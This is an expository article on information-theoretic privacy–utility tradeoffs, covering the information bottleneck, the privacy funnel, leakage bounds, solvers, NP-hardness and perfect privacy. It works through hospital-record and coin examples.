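# Information-theoretic tradeoffs between predicting the world and knowing little about one variable

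## Background: information, representations and one sensitive variable

Information theory measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. A privacy–utility tradeoff arises when people want data to stay informative in general but reveal little about one variable. The two aims conflict whenever that variable is correlated with the rest of the data.

A hospital might want to share patient records with outside researchers without letting anyone infer from them whether a patient has HIV. Each record holds age, postcode, test results, prescriptions and dates of visits. Deleting the diagnosis field is not enough, because a prescription for antiretroviral drugs reveals the diagnosis, and certain blood counts or a pattern of clinic visits suggest it. Deleting everything that correlates with the diagnosis may leave little, but if the hospital deletes only the most revealing fields,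 a reader can still make a good guess. This tradeoff can be drawn as a curve showing how useful the shared record can be for a given amount of inference about the diagnosis. The best possible curve depends on the joint statistics of records and diagnoses, not on anyone's skill at redaction. Developers face the same tradeoff when they want a language model to predict text well in general but to know little about one subject.

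X is the observed data, here the record without its diagnosis field. S is the sensitive variable, the diagnosis. T is the representation that the hospital computes from X and releases, possibly adding randomness, for example by blurring the patient's age. Y is the target that a legitimate user wants to predict, such as the length of the patient's next stay.

### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

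The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let X be the ordered pair of results from tossing two fair coins. X has four equally likely values, so H(X) = 2 bits. Let S be the first coin's result, with H(S) = 1 bit, and let Y be the number of heads. Y is 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, so H(Y) = 1.5 bits.

The conditional entropy H(S|Y) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. With zero heads or two, the first coin is certain. With one head it is as uncertain as before. Each of these happens half the time, so H(S|Y) = 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

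I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y) = 0.5 bits

It is symmetric in its two variables, never negative, and zero exactly when they are independent.

The chain rule splits the information about a pair into steps. Writing C for the second coin,

I(S,C;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(C;Y|S) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits

The last term is one bit because anyone who has seen the first coin can work out the second from the number of heads. Someone who has not seen the first coin learns only half a bit about the second from the number of heads. How much a message reveals therefore depends on what its reader already knows, which is important when the reader is an adversary.

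### The data processing inequality

The hospital's release procedure takes only the record X as input. A conditional distribution p(t|x) determines the representation T, and given X, T is independent of S and Y. Information theorists call this a Markov chain and write it as (S,Y) → X → T. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) stress in *The information bottleneck method* that this condition is not a modelling assumption. It describes how T is produced, and it holds for any procedure that uses only X. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) also covers a release mechanism with direct access to the sensitive data, which could fit its noise to each patient's actual diagnosis.

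From the Markov chain follows the data processing inequality, I(S;T) ≤ I(S;X). The proof takes one line, expanding I(S;X,T) by the chain rule in two ways:

I(S;X) + I(S;T|X) = I(S;T) + I(S;X|T)

The second term on the left is zero because T adds no information about S once X is known. The second term on the right cannot be negative. The release therefore contains no more information about the diagnosis than the record does. By the same reasoning, it contains no more information about the target, so I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;Y).

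The inequality also applies after T is released. Whatever a reader computes from T, with any amount of computing power, contains no more information about S than T itself does. A limit on I(S;T) therefore holds against any reader who has only T. A reader with other information may learn more. For example, if T records only whether the two coins match, T is independent of the first coin, but a reader who has also seen the second coin can deduce the first.

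### Three optimisation problems

Three problems formalise three different wishes about T. R and ε are limits that the designer chooses.

| Problem | Aim | Condition | T keeps | T discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | maximise I(Y;T) | I(X;T) ≤ R | what bears on the target | the rest of X, to save bits |
| Privacy funnel | minimise I(S;T) | I(X;T) ≥ R | any R bits' worth of X | what bears on the sensitive variable |
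| Version with a target | maximise I(Y;T) | I(S;T) ≤ ε | what bears on the target | what bears on the sensitive variable |

The information bottleneck is about compression, which Tishby and colleagues illustrate with speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who cares only about the words can compress the recording enormously without losing any of them. Someone who wants to identify the speaker has to keep other features. The choice of Y determines what counts as relevant. In practice people often replace the hard limit with a weighted tradeoff, minimising I(X;T) − β·I(Y;T) for different values of β. At β = 0 every input collapses to a single point, and as β grows T becomes arbitrarily detailed.

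*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) works out a simple case in which X is a fair coin flip and Y is a noisy copy of it. If the noise flips the copy one time in ten, X holds 0.53 bits about Y. The best compressed representation T is another noisy copy of X. If T has the same one-in-ten noise, it keeps 0.53 of the one bit in X and holds 0.32 bits about Y, which is 60 per cent of the information X holds about Y.

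*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) introduced the privacy funnel. It considers a user who discloses data to an analyst in return for some service. Encryption doesn't help, because the analyst is both the legitimate recipient and the potential adversary. The funnel seeks the T that leaks least about the sensitive variable while carrying at least R bits of any kind about X. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) instead maximises I(X;T) under a cap on leakage, which traces the same curve. Its example is a driver who wants to sell traffic measurements without revealing her exact location.

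The funnel is the bottleneck with its inequality reversed. If S replaces Y in the bottleneck, both problems involve I(X;T) and I(S;T). The bottleneck maximizes I(S;T) when I(X;T) is at most R bits, and the funnel minimizes I(S;T) when I(X;T) is at least R bits. With the two coins and R = 1, the bottleneck solution is to release the first coin, which leaks one bit about S. A funnel solution is to release the second coin, which leaks nothing. Both releases carry one bit about X, and other one-bit releases can leak any amount in between.

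*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) describes the tradeoff geometrically. The attainable pairs of I(X;T) and I(S;T) form a convex region, because a designer can always choose at random between two procedures and record the choice in T. The bottleneck curve is the region's upper edge. The funnel curve is its lower edge, the frontier of best attainable pairs of utility and leakage. Finding points on either curve means optimising over p(t|x). Neither problem is convex, and *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) shows that both are NP-hard.

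The version with a target suits a hospital that knows what its researchers want to predict. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, find the same structure in privacy, in fairness (where S might be ethnicity) and in the transfer of a predictor from one setting to another (where S labels the setting). They contrast this problem with the bottleneck, which limits only the number of bits and treats no variable as sensitive. The ideal T would keep everything about Y and nothing about S, but this is generally impossible when Y and S are dependent. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, observe that a T unrelated to X satisfies any cap on leakage but predicts nothing.

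The coins separate this problem from the funnel. Let the target Y be the number of heads, keep the first coin as S, and allow no leakage at all. Releasing the second coin gives half a bit about Y. Releasing whether the coins match gives a whole bit, since a match means zero heads or two and a mismatch means exactly one. In the funnel these releases are equally good, because each carries one bit about X. And no leak-free release can beat one bit here, since by the chain rule

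I(Y;T) ≤ I(S,Y;T) = I(S;T) + I(Y;T|S) ≤ 0 + H(Y|S) = 1 bit

Later models also limit complexity. For example, the CLUB framework in *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) maximises I(Y;T) while capping both leakage, I(S;T), and complexity, I(X;T). Removing the leakage cap recovers the bottleneck. Removing the complexity cap recovers the version with a target, and also setting Y = X recovers the funnel.

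### Logarithmic loss and the adversary's gain

The main reason to measure both utility and leakage by mutual information is its connection to logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gives probability q(s) to each possible value s has a loss of −log₂ q(s) when s turns out to be true. The loss is one bit if the forecaster gave the true value probability ½, and ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024. Developers train language models on this loss. At each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training lowers the average of −log q over the tokens that came next.

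Now let the forecaster be an adversary who wants to know S. Before the release she knows only the overall frequencies p. Her expected loss with forecast q is H(S) + D(p‖q), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions that is zero only when q = p. Her best forecast is therefore p itself, at a cost of H(S). After she sees T = t the same argument applies to the updated frequencies, and her best average cost falls to H(S|T). Her average gain is

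H(S) − H(S|T) = I(S;T)

Makhdoumi and colleagues measure leakage by this gain. The same calculation applies to the legitimate user, whose average gain in predicting Y is I(Y;T). Leakage and utility are thus both measured as the reduction in loss, in bits, from seeing T.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives an argument for preferring mutual information to other measures. It starts from an arbitrary loss function and defines the benefit of side information as the amount by which that information lowers the best achievable expected loss. It then requires that re-encoding a variable without losing anything relevant must not increase the measured benefit. For variables with three or more possible values, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. Many other measures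 also meet it when a variable has only two values, so the uniqueness result does not cover a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### What a limit on leakage guarantees

Real adversaries seldom care about log loss. An insurer who wants to turn away certain patients cares about guessing right. Makhdoumi and colleagues therefore prove a theorem for other costs. Let C(s,q) be the cost of holding belief q when the truth is s, and suppose that its absolute value never exceeds L. Then

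average gain from seeing T ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(S;T)

with the information in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of them). The argument begins with a single released value t. The adversary's gain from t is the cost of acting on her old belief minus the cost of acting on her new one, averaged over the updated frequencies of S. Averaged over the original frequencies, that difference could not be positive, because the old belief was optimal there. All of the gain must come from the shift between the two sets of frequencies, multiplied by at most 2L. Pinsker's inequality bounds the shift by the square root of a divergence, and averaging over t turns the divergence into I(S;T).

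The square root makes the guarantee loose. If a wrong guess scores +½ and a right one −½, then L = ½, and a leakage of 0.01 bits allows the adversary's chance of guessing right to rise by up to 12 percentage points. Cutting the leakage a hundredfold, to 0.0001 bits, lowers this bound only tenfold, to 1.2 points.

Asoodeh and colleagues justify the measure with Fano's inequality, which gives a more direct guarantee when the secret has many possible values. An adversary's probability of error is at least (H(S) − 1 − I(S;T)) / log₂|S|, where |S| is the number of values. If S is one of 1,024 equally likely diagnosis codes and the release leaks one bit, the adversary is wrong at least 80 per cent of the time. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the bound is zero or negative, so it gives no guarantee.

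A more serious weakness is that all of these are averages. Suppose the hospital's software prints the full diagnosis code for one patient in a thousand and releases nothing about the others. If the code has ten bits of entropy, the leakage is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 bits, the same small figure as before, even though the affected patients' codes are fully exposed. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) discusses such "name-and-shame" mechanisms and notes that a bound on mutual information allows rare disclosures of unlimited size.

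Mutual information can even be higher for the release that makes a secret harder to guess. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) compares two releases of a long secret. One lets an adversary guess the whole secret with probability at least 1/8, and the other with probability 2^(−7n+1), which is negligible for large n. If the secret is a random string of 8n bits, releasing it in full only when its last three bits are zero, which happens one time in eight, leaks about n + 0.17 bits. Always releasing the last n + 1 bits leaks more, n + 1 bits, although the other 7n − 1 bits stay completely unknown.

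One remedy is to assess each output separately. Pointwise maximal leakage, which *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) adopts, bounds what an adversary can gain from any single released value, so a rare but severe leak is not averaged away. Mutual information is also hard to estimate when the joint distribution is unknown, as Asoodeh and Calmon note. An average is a more suitable measure for a developer worried about a model's general competence in a subject than for a patient, because I(S;T) can be small even when the output reveals a lot about a few individuals.

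### The capability tax

Excluding a variable usually costs something. The capability tax is the loss of performance on wanted tasks that results from excluding the unwanted variable or domain. In the version with a target it has an exact lower limit:

I(X;Y) − max I(Y;T), with the maximum over all T such that I(S;T) ≤ ε

Under log loss, this is the increase in the lowest achievable average loss when predicting Y. For the coins, an unrestricted release carries 1.5 bits about the number of heads and the best leak-free release carries 1 bit, so the increase is half a bit.

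An actual system can lose more information than the data require. A designer who released the second coin would lose a whole bit, when she could have lost only half a bit by releasing whether the coins match. The predictive loss that people observe in a trained model likewise combines a part that the data impose with a part that comes from an imperfect method. Separating the two requires knowing where the frontier lies.

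## The privacy funnel on small discrete examples and census data

The funnel's frontier is easiest to find when X has only a few possible values. Fix a utility of u bits, and let L(u) be the smallest leakage of any release that carries at least that much information about X:

L(u) = min I(S;T), over all T with I(X;T) ≥ u

At u = 0 the hospital releases nothing and leaks nothing. At u = H(X) it has to release the whole record, which leaks I(S;X). In between, the curve depends on the full joint distribution of S and X, and nobody has a general formula for it. However, two straight lines confine it, as Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*:

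max{0, u − H(X|S)} ≤ L(u) ≤ u · I(S;X)/H(X)

### Two lines around the curve

The lower line follows from the chain rule. T depends on X alone, so adding S to X does not change what T reveals, and

I(X;T) = I(S,X;T) = I(S;T) + I(X;T|S)

The last term cannot exceed H(X|S), so I(S;T) ≥ I(X;T) − H(X|S). A release can carry at most H(X|S) bits about X that a reader who knows S doesn't already have, and any information beyond that must be about S. The two sides are equal exactly when S and T together determine X.

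For the upper line, suppose the hospital releases the whole record with probability λ and a blank page otherwise, deciding without looking at the record. A reader who gets the blank page learns nothing. A reader who gets the record learns, on average, H(X) bits about X and I(S;X) bits about S. The release therefore has utility λH(X) and leakage λI(S;X). Setting λ = u/H(X) gives utility u and leakage uI(S;X)/H(X), which is on the upper line, so the best release with utility u leaks no more than this.

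The lines meet at both ends, so they enclose a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (H(X|S), 0) and (H(X), I(S;X)). The curve inside it is convex, so each further bit of utility adds at least as much leakage as the one before. Each adds at most one bit of leakage, because a convex curve that ends on the lower line cannot be steeper than that line, which has slope 1.

The triangle's upper and lower lines can be far apart. Suppose a hospital record has 20 bits of entropy and holds half a bit about the diagnosis. On the lower line, the hospital could release 19.5 bits without leaking anything about the diagnosis, while on the upper line the same release would leak 0.49 bits. If S determines X, then H(X|S) = 0 and both lines have slope one, so the triangle has no width and every released bit is a bit about S.

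### A free bit

Let X be two fair bits and let S be the first of them, as with the two coins. Then H(X) = 2, H(X|S) = 1 and I(S;X) = 1. Releasing the second bit alone leaks nothing. To reach a utility u between 1 and 2 bits, the hospital always releases the second bit and adds the first with probability u − 1. This release leaks u − 1 bits, which matches the lower line, so it is optimal.

At u = 1.5, the best release leaks 0.5 bits. Releasing all of X three-quarters of the time and nothing otherwise has the same utility but leaks 0.75 bits. The two procedures differ only in what they withhold. When the second releases nothing, it withholds both bits, although only one is sensitive.

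### A noisy copy

Let X be a fair bit, and let S be another fair bit that agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. Then H(X) = 1, H(X|S) = 0.469 and I(S;X) = 0.531. The curve is the upper line, so revealing any information about X also reveals some about S. The lower line would allow 0.469 bits about X to be revealed without revealing anything about S.

To see why, take a single released value t. Suppose that a reader who sees it gives X = 1 a probability of (1 + r)/2, so that r = 0 means she has learned nothing and r = ±1 means she is certain. Since S agrees with X nine times in ten, she gives S = 1 a probability of (1 + 0.8r)/2. Her uncertainty about a bit with lean r is one bit minus

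g(r) = (1/ln 2) · (r²/2 + r⁴/12 + r⁶/30 + …)

The value t therefore gives her g(r) bits about X and g(0.8r) bits about S. Replacing r with 0.8r multiplies the first term of the series by 0.64, the second by 0.41, the third by 0.26, and so on. The ratio g(0.8r)/g(r) is a weighted average of these factors, and the smaller factors get more weight as r moves away from zero. The ratio is therefore lowest at r = ±1, where it equals g(0.8)/g(1) = 0.531. So every released value leaks at least 0.531 bits about S for each bit about X. Averaging over all values gives L(u) ≥ 0.531u, which is the upper line.

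The calculation also shows that faint hints about X leak the most per bit of utility, up to 0.64 bits. The noisy copy of X that solved the bottleneck problem leaks 0.32 bits for a utility of 0.531 bits. Revealing X with probability 0.531, and otherwise releasing nothing, has the same utility but leaks only 0.28 bits. Dikshtein and Shamai prove in *A Class of Nonbinary Symmetric Information Bottleneck Problems* that this all-or-nothing release is optimal whenever X is a fair bit and S is a symmetric noisy observation of it.

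Releasing either X or a blank stops being optimal once X has three values. In one of Dikshtein and Shamai's examples, X is uniform, and S equals X with probability 0.85 and otherwise takes one of the other two values, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05. Releasing X or a blank leaks 0.53 bits about S per bit of utility. If the hospital instead names one value that X does *not* have, picked at random from the two, it reveals 0.585 bits about X and leaks 0.276 bits about S, or 0.47 per bit. Dikshtein and Shamai find that the lowest possible leakage per bit in this example stays constant up to a utility of 0.59 bits, close to what this exclusion provides. It has to rise after that, since releasing everything leaks 0.53 per bit on average.

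### The same correlation with and without a free allowance

The noisy bit and the separate bits have different entropies, so comparing them is not quite fair. For a fair comparison, let S be a biased coin that lands heads about 12 per cent of the time, which gives it 0.531 bits of entropy. Let W be an independent coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, with 0.469 bits, and let X be the pair (S, W). Then H(X) = 1 and I(S;X) = 0.531, exactly as for the noisy copy, and the triangle is the same. But here the hospital can release W without revealing anything about S, and the curve follows the lower line.

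| Utility u (bits) | Minimum leakage when S is a separate part of X | Minimum leakage when X is a noisy copy of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 0.469 | 0 | 0.249 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.398 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Whether we can release information about X without revealing anything about S depends on whether some feature of X is independent of S, not on the amount of correlation between X and S. In the pair, W is such a feature. The noisy copy has no such feature, because X is a single bit and that bit is evidence about S.

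Pooling data reduces the leakage in the second example. Suppose we have ten independent pairs of noisy bits and release only whether the number of ones among the ten X bits is odd or even. This is one full bit about the X bits. To predict it from the S bits, someone has to guess whether the number of disagreements is odd, and with ten pairs the probability of that is close to one half. The leakage is 0.008 bits, compared with 0.531 for a bit released from a single pair. Calmon and colleagues show that the leakage per bit for the first bits released falls at least exponentially as the number of pairs grows. But hardly anyone wants to know whether a count is odd, so some of the information the funnel can release with little leakage may be useless to a real user.

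### When the record determines the sensitive variable

There is an exact solution for one large class of problems. Liu and Wang (2020) prove in *Robust Privatization with Non-Specific Tasks and the Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff* that if S is a function of X, then

L(u) = 0 for u ≤ H(X) − H(S), and L(u) = u − (H(X) − H(S)) above that

The curve is the lower line, since H(X|S) = H(X) − H(S) when X determines S. We still need to prove that some release reaches the corner of the triangle.

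Suppose that patients have one of three equally common conditions, A, B or C. Call the condition X, and let the secret S be whether a patient has A. The hospital labels each patient 1 or 2. Patients with B get 1, patients with C get 2, and for patients with A the hospital tosses a fair coin. The labels are evenly split both among patients with A and among the others, so the label is independent of the secret. It still carries two thirds of a bit about the condition, which is exactly H(X|S).

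The same construction works in general. For each value s of the sensitive variable, the hospital divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each x compatible with s, with lengths p(x|s). Given a patient's x, it releases a random point from the corresponding segment. The point is uniformly distributed whatever s is, so it leaks nothing about s. Someone who knows s can recover x from the segment the point falls in, so the point carries H(X|S) bits about x. To disclose more than that, the hospital sometimes releases the full record instead of the point, and each extra bit about x then leaks one bit about s.

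A yes-or-no secret has at most one bit of entropy. If the record determines the secret, the hospital can therefore release all but at most one bit of the record without revealing anything about the secret, however large the record is. These bits count toward I(X;T), but a user who does not know S may find them awkward to use, because label 1 means "B, or possibly A", and a point on the interval can stand for quite different records depending on s.

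Liu and Wang also treat records made of independent parts, where each part determines its own share of the secret. They prove that processing each part separately loses nothing. In their example, each of five parts has 10 bits, 8 of them sensitive, and an analyst needs three of the parts. She can get six bits of what she needs without any leakage. Each further bit leaks one bit of the secret if the designer prepared for the right three parts, and three bits if the designer prepared for a set that shares only one part with hers. If the designer prepares for five candidate sets at once, each further bit leaks 5/3 bits, whichever of the five is hers.

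### Merging values

For other distributions people have to search for good releases. Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm in 2014 along with the funnel itself. It makes X vaguer one step at a time:

1. Start with T = X, which has the highest utility and the highest leakage.
2. For every pair of values of T, work out the utility and the leakage that would result from merging the two into one.
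3. Rule out the pairs whose merger would push I(X;T) below the required u.
4. Merge the remaining pair that lowers I(S;T) the most, and go back to step 2. Stop when no permissible pair is left.

The second step is cheap, because a merger affects only the two values involved. If T takes the values i and j with probabilities p(i) and p(j), merging them lowers the leakage by

(p(i) + p(j)) · H(S | i or j) − p(i) · H(S|i) − p(j) · H(S|j)

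This quantity is large when i and j indicate different values of S, and zero when they have the same implications for S. The algorithm therefore merges cases with different implications for S, whereas an algorithm for the bottleneck merges cases with similar ones.

On the two fair bits with u = 1, the algorithm finds an optimal solution. It starts with the four values of X kept separate, which gives a utility of 2 bits and a leakage of 1 bit. It first merges 00 and 10, which differ only in the first bit, and this lowers both utility and leakage by half a bit. It then merges 01 and 11, so T is the second bit, with a utility of 1 bit and no leakage. If it had started by merging 00 and 11, T would have ended up indicating whether the two bits match, which is just as good.

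The algorithm does badly on the three conditions. When the required utility u is 0.6 bits, it merges A with B (or with C), which leaves 0.92 bits of utility and 0.25 bits of leakage. Merging again would leave a single value and no utility, so the algorithm stops there. The coin-tossing labels have enough utility, 0.67 bits, and leak nothing, but the algorithm cannot find them because merging always sends a given x to the same t, without randomising.

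### The 1994 census

Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a sample from the 1994 US census. The sensitive variable S was a person's age and whether their income was above $50,000. The data X to be released were age, gender and education. With seven age groups, two genders and four levels of education, X has 56 possible values, and S has 14.

Age is part of both S and X, which determines much of the curve in advance. Given S, only gender and education remain unknown in X, and their eight combinations carry at most 3 bits. By the lower line, any release with more than 3 bits about X must leak at least the excess. A full release of X would carry at most 5.8 bits and would leak all the information in the age group, plus whatever gender and education add about income, which is at most one bit. The test is thus closer to the case of two separate bits than to the noisy copy. Most of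 the conflict comes from age, which is plainly both sensitive and part of the data.

The paper runs the algorithm for a range of utilities, along with a companion version that looks for releases that leak a lot for their utility, by merging values to lower I(X;T) while keeping I(S;T) above a floor. Plotting both results gives a lower and an upper curve with a band between them. A release designed only for utility could land anywhere in the band, so the band's width at a given utility roughly measures the benefit of optimising. Neither curve is a true limit. Each merger is the best available at that step, but the paper gives no guarantee for the final result, and better releases may lie below the lower curve.

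Later algorithms did find better ones on other data. Ding and Sadeghi (2019), in *A Submodularity-based Agglomerative Clustering Algorithm for the Privacy Funnel*, merge whole groups of values at once. Checking every possible group is impractical, since n values have 2ⁿ subsets. But they show that the quantity to minimise is a difference of two submodular functions (set functions with diminishing returns), and fast methods exist for finding local optima of such differences. On age, sex and cholesterol data from Hungarian heart patients, their algorithm generally leaked less than pairwise merging at the same utility, and it ran much faster. In one run, the pairwise algorithm took 107 mergers to go from 197 values to 90 and assessed more than a million pairs, while the group version needed only a few steps.

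Both of these algorithms only merge, whereas the solver in *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel* (Huang and El Gamal, 2024) allows T to be random. It minimises I(S;T) − β·I(X;T) for different weights β. It replaces the concave part of this expression with its tangent, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats until the value settles. An earlier solver with randomised releases, in *A Linearly Convergent Douglas-Rachford Splitting Solver for Markovian Information-Theoretic Optimization Problems* (2022), had also achieved lower leakage than merging.

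Huang and El Gamal test their solver on an example in which X and S have three values each and X is uniform. Merging values of X can produce only three levels of utility: zero, 0.92 bits and 1.58 bits. With merging alone, one bit of utility therefore requires releasing X in full, which leaks 0.66 bits. The solver found a release with about one bit of utility and 0.3 bits of leakage. A simpler method achieves much of this gain. Merging the best pair leaks 0.23 bits, and choosing at random between that merger and the full X gives one bit of utility with 0.29 bits of leakage. So a simple way to improve the greedy algorithm is to run it at several utility levels and choose at random between neighbouring results.

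### Why the curve is hard to compute

Each of these methods guarantees at most a local optimum. The leakage I(S;T) is a convex function of the probabilities p(t|x), which would normally make it easy to minimise, but the set of releases that meet the utility condition is not convex. For example, let X be a fair coin. Releasing the face that came up and releasing the opposite face both carry one bit about X, but averaging their probabilities p(t|x) gives a random face that is independent of the coin and has zero utility. A search that only moves downhill can therefore get stuck at a release that is not the best one. Huang and El Gamal restarted their solver from ten random points for each of 256 settings, on a problem with three values.

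The non-convexity can be removed by making the problem larger. Each value of T leaves the reader with some set of beliefs about X. The designer can list a fine grid of possible beliefs and choose how often the release should produce each one. The utility and the leakage are both linear in these frequencies, and so is the requirement that the beliefs average out to the original distribution of X. The problem is then a linear programme, which reliable methods can solve. If X has two values, a grid with steps of one per cent has 101 points. With the 56 values of the census data, it has more than 10⁴² points, too many for any computer to store.

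Probably no method avoids this difficulty for every distribution. In October 2026, Roberto Bruno and Ugo Vaccaro proved in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that a fast method for either problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, a large class that includes scheduling and route planning. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

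The proof starts from CLIQUE, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a graph contains a k-clique, which is a set of k vertices that are all joined to one another. Bruno and Vaccaro turn any graph into a joint distribution of S and X so that a single point on the funnel curve gives the answer.

The construction first enlarges the graph by adding k − 3 new vertices for each original edge and joining them to each other and to both ends of the edge, so each original edge has its own clique of k − 1 vertices. This creates no new k-clique. X is an edge of the enlarged graph, with a direction, drawn uniformly at random. S sometimes identifies X. Otherwise, S gives two edges that cannot belong to a common clique, one of which is X, without indicating which.

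Now suppose each value of T confines X to the edges of some clique. S leaves at most two candidates for X, and only one of them can be in that clique. S and T together therefore determine X, which is the condition for being on the lower line. One such release is the name of the added clique that contains X. Its utility is log₂ N bits, where N is the number of original edges.

To stay on the line with less utility, a release must be vaguer, which requires a clique with more edges. A k-clique in the original graph would be such a clique. When X falls inside it, the release can sometimes specify the k-clique instead of the smaller added one, which brings the utility just below log₂ N. If the graph has no k-clique, every release with utility below log₂ N lies strictly above the line. Computing L(u) for u slightly below log₂ N would therefore show whether the graph has a k-clique, because L(u)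 is on the line only if it does.

The two cases differ by at least 5/(8|X|²) bits of leakage, where |X| is the number of values X can take, so an approximate answer with an error of up to 1/(4|X|²) would still be enough to tell them apart. Approximating the funnel to this accuracy is therefore NP-hard too. The hardness proof for the bottleneck covers somewhat larger errors, of order 1/|X|^(1+α) for any fixed α > 0.

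### What hardness means for real data

For the census data, with 56 values, 1/(4|X|²) is 0.00008 bits, an error too small to matter to a hospital or statistics office. The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that finds every funnel curve to within a hundredth of a bit, and Bruno and Vaccaro list hardness at a constant error as an open question. The theorem also does not apply to any table of fixed size, since it describes how the amount of computation must grow as |X| increases.

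The hardness result is also about the worst case. The hard distributions build S from the cliques of a difficult graph, and there is no reason to expect patient records or census returns to look like that. The curve has a simple formula when S is a function of X, or a symmetric noisy copy of a fair bit, and Bruno and Vaccaro suggest looking for other structural conditions that make the problem easy. But nobody has shown that typical data are easy. The good results of merging on heart patients show only that one heuristic beats another, because no one knows the true optimum for those data.

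For large records, the first obstacle is the number of possible values. A record with 200 yes-or-no fields has 2²⁰⁰ of them, so even an algorithm whose running time was proportional to |X| would be useless, and no hospital has enough patients to estimate the joint distribution that all these methods take as input. The two straight lines require only H(X) and H(X|S). A good predictive model's average log loss on the records estimates H(X) when the model isn't given the diagnosis and H(X|S) when it is.

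## Revealing nothing about the variable: exact independence and text embeddings

The full funnel curve is hard to compute, but the point on it for the most useful release with zero leakage is often much easier to find. Zero leakage means that T and S are statistically independent, which information theorists call perfect privacy. This is a stronger guarantee than a small value of I(S;T) because no released value changes a reader's beliefs about S. It therefore rules out the rare but severe disclosures that can occur even when average leakage is small. However, it may require withholding everything useful in the record. With two separate fair bits, the hospital could release one without leakage, but with the noisy copy it could release nothing.

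### Which changes of belief are safe

Suppose a reader sees the released value t and updates her beliefs about X from p(x) to p(x|t). T depends on S only through X, so her new probability for each value of S is

p(s|t) = Σ p(s|x) p(x|t), summed over x

Independence requires this to equal p(s) for every t. Since p(s) is the same sum with p(x) in place of p(x|t), the condition becomes

Σ p(s|x) [p(x|t) − p(x)] = 0, for every s and t

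Let P(S|X) be the matrix of the probabilities p(s|x), with a row for each value of S and a column for each value of X. The condition requires that multiplying this matrix by the reader's change of belief gives zero, which means the change must lie in the matrix's null space. A release can therefore be independent of S and still informative about X if and only if the null space contains a nonzero vector, a test that Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) use in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*.

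For the noisy copy, the matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Only the zero vector satisfies both equations, so any release that changes the reader's beliefs about X also changes her beliefs about S.

In one of Rassouli and Gündüz's examples, it is possible to disclose more while revealing nothing about the variable. In medical terms, X could be the number of medicines a patient takes, and the variable S could be whether the patient has a certain diagnosis.

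| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 | X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Probability of the diagnosis | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of no diagnosis | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are P(S|X). Overall, 46.25 per cent of patients have the diagnosis, and a leak-free release must keep the reader's estimate at exactly that figure. Releasing only whether a patient takes "one or two" or "three or four" medicines gives estimates of 46.7 and 45 per cent, so it still leaks 0.00015 bits. No other way of merging the four values gives exact independence. However, a randomised release can leave the reader believing that X is 1 with probability 0.675 and 2 with probability 0.325, which makes her estimate 0.675 × 0.3 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.4625, the same as the overall rate.

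### The linear program

Many other beliefs about X also give 0.4625. Together they form a convex shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. The best release leaves the reader with as little uncertainty about X as possible. Entropy is concave, so replacing any belief inside the shape with a suitable mixture of corners lowers the average uncertainty. The designer therefore only needs to consider the corners.

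When S has two values, each corner involves at most two values of X, one with a diagnosis rate below the average and one with a rate above it. Here there are four corners:

| Possible values of X | Reader's probabilities | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | How often the best release produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.910 | 0.698 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.188, 0.812 | 0.696 | 0.154 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.156, 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.148 |
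| 3 or 4 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.954 | 0 |

The frequencies in the last column are the unknowns in a linear program. It is the same kind of program as the one for the full funnel curve, but it uses the corners instead of a fine grid of beliefs.

In practice the hospital would release "1 or 3" for every patient on three medicines and "2 or 4" for every patient on four. Patients on one medicine would get "1 or 2" 94 per cent of the time and "1 or 3" otherwise. Patients on two would get "1 or 2" 91 per cent of the time and "2 or 4" otherwise. The remaining uncertainty is 0.835 bits, so the release carries 0.915 of the 1.75 bits in X and nothing about the diagnosis. (Rassouli and Gündüz print 0.906 bits, apparently because they swapped two digits in the remaining uncertainty.)

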